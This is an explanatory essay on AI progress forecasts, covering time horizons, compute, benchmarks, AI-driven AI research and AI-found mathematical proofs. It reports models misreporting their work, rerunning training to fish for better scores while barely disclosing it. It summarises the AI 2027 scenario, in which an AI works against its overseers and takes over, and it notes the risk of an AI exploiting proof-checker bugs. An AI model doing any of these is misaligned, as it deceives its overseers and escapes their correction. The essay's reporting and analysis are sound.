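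METR published new results in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). METR had to add much longer tasks to measure this, because its previous task set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

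Even specialists had expected slower progress. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had just reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

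The doubling time is one of the better-supported figures. It was about seven months before 2024 and has been about three and a half since, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November results show no sign of one. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a similar change in an index that combines many benchmarks. The best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and the acceleration began around the time the first reasoning models appeared.

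LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings, but that would move a forecast by only about five months if each doubling took four months.

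A more serious problem is that some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether tasks that take months include another easy stretch or a hard one.

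### How long until a month of work

A full-time worker puts in about 167 hours a month. Sarma and colleagues think people who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. An AI that could do a month's work would be well past that point.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. Reaching 167 hours from there takes about 5.75 doublings (log<sub>2</sub>(167/3.1)). The table compares this with METR's November result and with an estimate from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). That estimate, an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, is based on internal data about work that OpenAI employees gave to the company's models.

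| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | If each takes four months | If each takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, May 2026 (Mythos Preview, 80% success) | 5.75 | 23 months: April 2028 | 40 months: September 2029 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 (METR's newest result) | 2.1 | 8 months: July 2027 | 14 months: January 2028 |
| 16 minutes, October 2026 (OpenAI's internal work, 80% success) | 9.3 | 37 months: November 2029 | 65 months: March 2032 |

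The first two rows are closer than they look. METR's best-known figures are for 50% success. If the working week is also a 50% figure, and the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long, as in the earlier example, then models can do about eight hours of work at 80% success. A working month is 4.4 doublings longer, so models would reach it in spring 2028 if each doubling took four months.

The third row depends on a different kind of task, which causes a much longer delay than any plausible error in METR's measurements would. The row also assumes AI improves as quickly at real work as at METR's tasks, which Naam thinks is far too optimistic.

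None of these dates is a forecast of AGI. METR warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that software can't score. When METR tested models in other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different starting points. An AI could therefore have a month-long horizon in software and a horizon of hours or less in some other work that AGI would have to do.

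### Compute, methods and money

Developers have increased the computing power they use to train leading models by more than fourfold a year since about 2010. They have also made software progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats as a reduction in the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> two years later. If compute also grew fourfold a year, the combined effect would be the same as compute growing 24-fold a year with no new methods.

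Other estimates differ a great deal. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, starts from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and separates the effect of better methods from that of larger models. It estimates a gain of about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. For 2023 to 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year. That figure includes post-training and measures how much less compute developers need to reach a level that someone has already reached. Catching up is probably easier than leading, since followers know what is possible and can often learn from the leader's model.

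Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> by outside estimates, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than five times as much compute. If compute had grown fourfold a year for three years, they would have used 64 times as much.

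This makes the second premise more plausible, because progress depends less on ever-larger training runs than many people assumed. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and many methods help more as models get larger. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would gain less from inventing such methods.

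Compute can't keep growing fourfold each year for long. The best chips improve by about 35% a year, so developers would need roughly three times as many chips each year to sustain that growth. A developer that started with 100,000 chips would need about 7.7 million after four years. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster would need more than 11 gigawatts, about the output of 11 large nuclear reactors. Manufacturers would also have to produce that many chips, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

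Growth in compute will therefore probably slow by the early 2030s, unless AI has become valuable enough to pay for much more. AGI is more likely to arrive in the next few years, while compute is growing quickly, than in a similar period afterwards. If it has not arrived by about 2031, a forecaster should push the expected date back by more than the time that has passed. The main exception is AI research done by AI, which could keep methods improving quickly even if compute growth slowed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they shortened their timelines mainly because of evidence of this effect.

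### Saturated tests and tidy tasks

FrontierMath's hardest problems, Tier 4, went from very difficult to nearly useless as a measure of progress in 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years.

Results like this are good evidence that people underestimate AI, but they are harder to use to forecast AGI. A model that scores 97.6% is not 20 times as intelligent as one that scores 5%, and once a model solves nearly every problem, the test can't measure how much better the next one is. Many people would once have expected a machine that could solve these problems to be generally intelligent. Astra can solve them but still makes mistakes in ordinary work, so either AGI is very close or difficult mathematics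 requires less general ability than people thought.

METR's tasks, like most tests, favour work that software can check, but its November results include some tasks chosen to correct this bias. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

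Models are improving at this kind of work, though. Faisal reports that a year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above" it. There were too few such tasks to establish a trend.

Naam's comparison is the most direct evidence that results on tidy tasks overstate what AI can do. At 80% success, the time horizon on real work was about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

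The exact ratios are less reliable because Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's index into METR hours instead of measuring them directly. He also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If a quarter of employees' requests lacked essential information, no AI could succeed 80% of the time. But the gap has roughly tripled since June, and impossible tasks would explain that only if they had become more common.

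A low success rate matters less when someone can check the results. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of writing a correct program, and a test shows which attempts work. Five independent attempts then have a 97% chance of producing at least one correct program. But a lawyer who asks for five contracts gains little over asking for one if she can't tell which are sound.

Even in software, repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent. On tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help with the mixed group but not with the tasks it always failed. The 80% horizon is therefore a better guide than the 50% horizon to the work people could hand over without checking, and even 80% reliability is too low for many jobs. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring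 it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, rejects the third premise. He argues that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to plan by predicting the effects of their actions. People and animals learn much of this by seeing and acting, so he doesn't expect training on more text to provide it. If he is right, language models could keep improving on METR's tasks for years without becoming AGI.

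LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a probability e of sending the answer permanently off course, the chance that n tokens are all acceptable is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, while a 10,000-token answer has less than a one in 20,000 chance.

The arithmetic is correct, but models can now finish week-long tasks, which usually take far more than 10,000 tokens. They can do this because few errors are permanent. For example, a model can run a program it wrote, detect that it fails and fix the mistake. LeCun's argument is more convincing for work in which mistakes can go unnoticed for years, such as choosing a research project that turns out to have been pointless.

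His predictions about particular abilities have done badly. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 got his example right within a year. Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar problems of ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to reconcile with the view that language models mainly repeat patterns from their training.

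LeCun could reply that Astra is no longer just a language model. Developers have added reinforcement learning, tools and ways to store notes, and each supplies something that predicting text did not. But companies can keep adding what is missing without starting again, so his objection gives less reason to expect a long delay.

In late 2024 LeCun thought human-level AI would take several years and perhaps a decade, so it could arrive by about 2034. In January 2025 he predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use the existing kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. He has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop AI that learns how the world behaves. So he disagrees with the lab leaders more about how to build AGI than about whether it could arrive in the next decade. If his approach succeeds first, AGI might still come soon, but trends in today's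 language models would have been a poor way to predict it.

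## Whether AI can take over AI research

People did nearly all the work of improving AI for most of the years that researchers measured these trends. If AI now does much of that work, and faster, extrapolating the old trends will give dates for AGI that are too late. The shortest timelines assume this will happen. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

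The argument for an intelligence explosion is that better AI does research faster, the research produces still better AI, and progress that used to take years eventually takes months or weeks. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. This feedback loop speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

### A simple model of the feedback loop

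Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed number of computers. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work those computers can do, so doubling it lets them run twice as many AI researchers. Now suppose efficiency doubles r times whenever the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

If r is 2 and the first doubling of research takes 12 months, efficiency doubles twice in that time, so the computers then do research four times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but at that speed it takes only 6 months. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises only about 1.4-fold, and the next doubling takes about 17 months.

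| Doubling of total research | Time needed if r = 2 | Time needed if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 17 months |
| Third | 3 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 34 months |
| Gain in efficiency after all four | 256-fold | 4-fold |

When r is 2, the doubling times never add up to more than 24 months, however many doublings there are. In reality, the doublings can't keep getting faster forever, because training a new model takes time and there must be some limit to how efficient software can get. But efficiency could rise enormously before reaching that limit.

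Nobody knows the value of r. AI companies have been hiring researchers and buying chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of their progress came from the added researchers and how much from the added chips.

Scarce computing power could stop the acceleration even if r is well above 1, because more AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so four times as much labour produces only twice as much research. In the example with r = 2, every doubling would then take 12 months and progress would not accelerate.

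This constraint would slow AI research less if AI learned to get more information from small experiments, and more if the value of many ideas became clear only in very large training runs.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

The most detailed public account of an intelligence explosion is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and several co-authors. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional American company called OpenBrain:

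1. In 2025, AI agents are useful but clumsy. OpenBrain builds enormous data centres and trains its models to be good at AI research.
2. In early 2026, AI takes over much of the company's routine coding, and OpenBrain improves its methods about 50% faster than it could without AI. Later that year, China combines its main AI projects.
3. In early 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model. By March, OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any person, and its research goes about four times as fast.
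4. By September 2027, a new model is better than the company's human researchers at research as well. The staff find evidence that it is working against them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

The scenario then splits. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the model because China is only a few months behind. The model designs a superintelligent successor loyal to it rather than to people. The successor gains the government's trust, builds an economy run by robots and, in 2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

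In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the model. OpenBrain returns to AI whose reasoning people can read and builds a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. By 2030 most people are rich and a few dozen are extremely powerful. Co-author Scott Alexander calls this kind of outcome "technofeudalism" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and expects space colonisation to begin around the same time.

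A scenario as specific as *AI 2027* is very unlikely to come true in every detail. Its predicted pace is the most useful part, because it comes with dates and numbers that anyone can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario also predicted that China would combine its AI projects. This had not happened by the summer of 2026, so the prediction was wrong or at least early.

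### How the forecasts changed

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were already later. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. The authors' group, the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecasts several times since.

| Date of revision | Milestone | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Three to five years later than in the group's previous model |
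| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo's median moved from about the end of 2028 to 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher meets a higher bar, where the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

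The December dates were later largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought their dates forward again because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. With time horizons doubling every four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

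In August the group added a method that doesn't need a time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how much AI speeds up coding and how fast that speed-up is growing. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast as normal. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving an estimate of May 2028 for the automated coder. Methods based on time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, but Kokotajlo had to guess important numbers for all three methods.

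The largest change came on November 10. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their methods give arrival dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

These dates are only partly independent. The biggest reason for the revision was a single METR report on Anthropic, and several of the methods rely on that report or on Anthropic's own figures. Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as METR's estimate by November. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and it could not say with confidence where the model had gone wrong. The model's forecast may have been too low, but METR's estimate may also be too high.

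### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

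METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period from March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks the lower figure may mean that Anthropic's results understated its earlier progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

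Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The redactions include the reasons for thinking that AI caused the acceleration. METR was free to state its overall conclusions, so readers have the judgement of a respected outside group but lack the means to evaluate it.

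Anthropic itself had been slightly more cautious. In August it told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible in a private version of the same document that it had passed that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reported in July that the GPT-5.6 models were below OpenAI's own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

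Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the report, points out that better methods are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace through methods alone would require more than doubling their contribution. If extra computing power adds 4 points a year to a capability score and better methods add 6, the total is 10. To reach 20 with computing power still adding 4, better methods would have to add 16, or 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the improvement is due to AI.

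Labour is only one of the things needed to find better methods. If it matters as much as computing power, it has to increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This would be equivalent to giving every researcher at Anthropic ten days of work for each calendar day.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close. But both figures may be too high, since people who work with impressive AI may overestimate how much it helps. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

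If Cotra is right about labour, the process modelled in the previous subsections is already partly happening, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months. This doesn't show that acceleration will continue, because companies may not notice a shortage of experiments or good ideas until the other work has become very fast.

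### Writing code and speeding up research

AI companies often cite the share of their code that AI writes, and Amodei made a well-known forecast about it in 2025. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

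None of these figures measures the speed of research. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time writing code and the rest choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI wrote all her code instantly, she would finish projects only about 1.7 times as fast. She would gain less if she had to spend time checking the code.

AI research also involves many kinds of work. Epoch AI divides AI research and development into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates how far AI can automate each one. A company could automate coding almost completely and still need people for many of the other tasks.

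Extra code may also be less valuable than code people used to write by hand. Thomas Kwa of METR has analysed what an eightfold increase in code implies about research speed, though others at METR disagree with his conclusions. One person discussing his analysis suggested that making code easier to produce lets teams test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Anthropic agrees that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

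Research staff put the gain lower. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of them how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if the answer were accurate, a company whose researchers each produced four times as much would not necessarily improve its models four times as fast.

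AI can also help in ways that the share of code it writes doesn't measure. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were useful but saved Anthropic much less than four years of labour.

Controlled tests are more informative than these reports. For each new model, Anthropic measures how much it can speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and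 asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

Both tests set a fixed goal that a computer can score. They are good evidence that AI speeds up this part of research, and that newer models speed it up more than older ones. But in most research, somebody first has to decide which goal is worth pursuing.

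### Whether AI can do a whole research project

OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern by September 2026 still allowed for a human supervisor. An intelligence explosion would eventually require AI that can do research without one, because people could otherwise become the slowest part of the process.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a new training method. The researchers chose a recent human invention, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen that method, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. The models had to devise their own method, build it, test it and beat a strong existing one.

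Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after correcting for how much it slowed training. A more generous reading, without that correction, would put it at 35%. Sol seemed to have adapted existing techniques instead of inventing one. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which made chance differences look like progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up barely mentioned them. A person would have to check everything a model like this produced, which would cancel out some of the time it saved.

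The test sets a tough standard because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and many human projects fail. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same baseline and budget and measure how often they succeeded. The test also covers only one problem. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, did better, but they had probably seen the human method in their training data. They still couldn't fully match it, so having the right idea was not the only difficulty.

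In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the CRUX test of open-ended research, in which reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions.

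The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored its papers only 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half of its $3,000. AI reviewers correctly identified many weaknesses, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else.

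The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Blind reviewers would avoid this bias, but they would know much less about the subject, and their decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The small sample of two papers is a more serious limit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model was probably not the main problem.

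Anthropic has reported a more successful project. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The agents' method also did not carry over well to full-sized models. Agents failed in the other two tests largely because they were bad at judging their own work, but in this project they received a score for it.

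AI's judgement may be improving too. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher using Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The company picked only moments when the researcher had made a mistake, and another copy of Claude judged the answers. The scores therefore don't show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers, and the increase is more informative than the level.

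Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even without good judgement, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people still had to do 10% of the work at their usual speed, AI could make research up to ten times as fast. This could explain how Anthropic's progress doubled while agents working alone still produced bad papers. But the speed-up would stop at ten times unless AI took over more of the work, so AI that only assists researchers could bring AGI forward by years without causing an intelligence explosion.

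The failures are therefore stronger evidence against the most extreme forecasts than against short timelines in general. They also involved models from the summer of 2026, and both groups plan to test newer ones. If an agent could reliably produce research that human researchers would accept, the November forecasts would be much easier to believe.

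## How fast more intelligence would speed up science and medicine

AI agents have done their best research on problems where a computer could score the results. This helps explain why, as of December 2026, AI has changed mathematics far more than medicine. A mathematician can check a proof without a laboratory, while a new drug needs years of tests in people. The leaders' largest promise, Amodei's century of progress in biology in five to ten years, depends on how much AI can shorten that testing.

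### Four proofs in seven weeks

Between October 6 and November 23, 2026, AI systems proved four conjectures that mathematicians and computer scientists had been unable to prove for 17 to 167 years.

The **Riemann hypothesis**, from 1859, is about prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The hypothesis puts a tight limit on how wrong that estimate can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

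On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the search to the right full-scale version of that combination. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" and made a crucial suggestion that astonished him. The advances behind the proof took less than six weeks, from a result OpenAI announced on October 6 to November 16.

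**VP ≠ VNP** compares two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, so a computer can calculate it for a grid with n rows in roughly n³ steps. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. With 50 rows, the determinant takes roughly 125,000 steps and the permanent about a thousand trillion.

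Anthropic released an AI-written proof on November 23 that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, and OpenAI released another later that day. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must eventually grow faster than any fixed power of n. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes that neither proof uses the research programme that people had developed to attack this question. He adds that the bound is still far below 2<sup>n</sup>, so nobody yet knows how hard the permanent is to compute.

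The **Unique Games Conjecture** is about problems for which finding the best answer takes too long, so people settle for a good one. One example is splitting a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between them. A standard method guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as solving a huge family of problems that computer scientists think no fast method can solve.

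OpenAI's proof was one of 372 results it released on October 6 (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). People's main role was to choose the questions. Most of these results came from a single prompt, according to reporting summarised in *No. 035* (Torres, 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it. *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how three other computer scientists heard rumours of an AI proof and rushed to publish their own milestone result first.

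The **Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture**, from 2009, implies that quantum computers usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. If it is true, some single bit of the data always has a noticeable influence on the answer, so an ordinary computer can read that bit, find the next influential one, and continue until the answer is almost certain.

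A startup called Physical Superintelligence found the proof by running its own research system on an unreleased Claude model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, stresses that the result doesn't affect the main uses people want quantum computers for, such as factoring large numbers and simulating chemistry. Four human experts have already understood the proof and written an explanation. Aaronson thinks people would very probably have found a proof within some years, so in this case AI may have saved years of work without doing anything beyond human ability.

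Mathematicians already believed most of these statements, but AI has also overturned expectations. Many experts were confident that the time needed to multiply two large n-by-n grids of numbers could be brought close to n². Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved the true exponent is 9/4. He had not expected a proof that it was above 2 much sooner than a solution to P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

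### Why mathematics suits AI

All four proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, assumptions and results it already has. It dates from 2013 and reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

Alpöge's proof shows how much difference this makes. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to get through them. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers established the following in about a day:

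1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts had already vetted it.
2. The code runs without errors. Dozens of people tried it.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, agreed.

Using several programs protects against a bug in any one of them. Some mathematicians had worried that an AI might find such a bug and exploit it instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports seeing no AI do this without being asked, but AI had become very good at finding such bugs. Breitner therefore built a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof.

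Models are easier to train on mathematics, as on code, because their work is easy to check. Easy checking also lets a model working on a new problem discard thousands of bad ideas using only computing time, without anyone having to grow a cell culture or recruit a patient.

People still need much longer to understand a proof than a computer needs to check it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude has since cut the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to understand. In another case, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, which they had verified and then simplified.

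A count of theorems is also a poor measure of practical benefits. One of OpenAI's October results broke a speed limit for multiplying large numbers that had stood since the 1960s, but the improvement is too small to make any real computer run noticeably faster.

These results are strong evidence for part of Amodei's forecast, since his definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems. They are weaker evidence about other sciences. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. A model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. People had already posed all four problems, whereas Hassabis's Einstein test requires a model to come up with a new theory.

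### Finding a drug faster and testing it faster

Suppose a drug takes four years to find and six years to test in people. If AI finds it ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4, so the whole process is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI found the drug instantly, testing would still take six years.

AI could also increase the number of drugs that researchers pursue at once. With ten times as many good candidates, ten times as many drugs might reach patients each year, although each would take almost as long as before. A forecast of a century's progress in ten years could therefore come true even if no drug took much less than six years to test, as long as enough were tested at the same time.

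The table shows how much the pace of drug approvals depends on testing, even if powerful AI immediately made drug discovery ten times as fast and produced ten times as many good drugs. Approvals continue at the old rate until the first of these drugs finish their tests.

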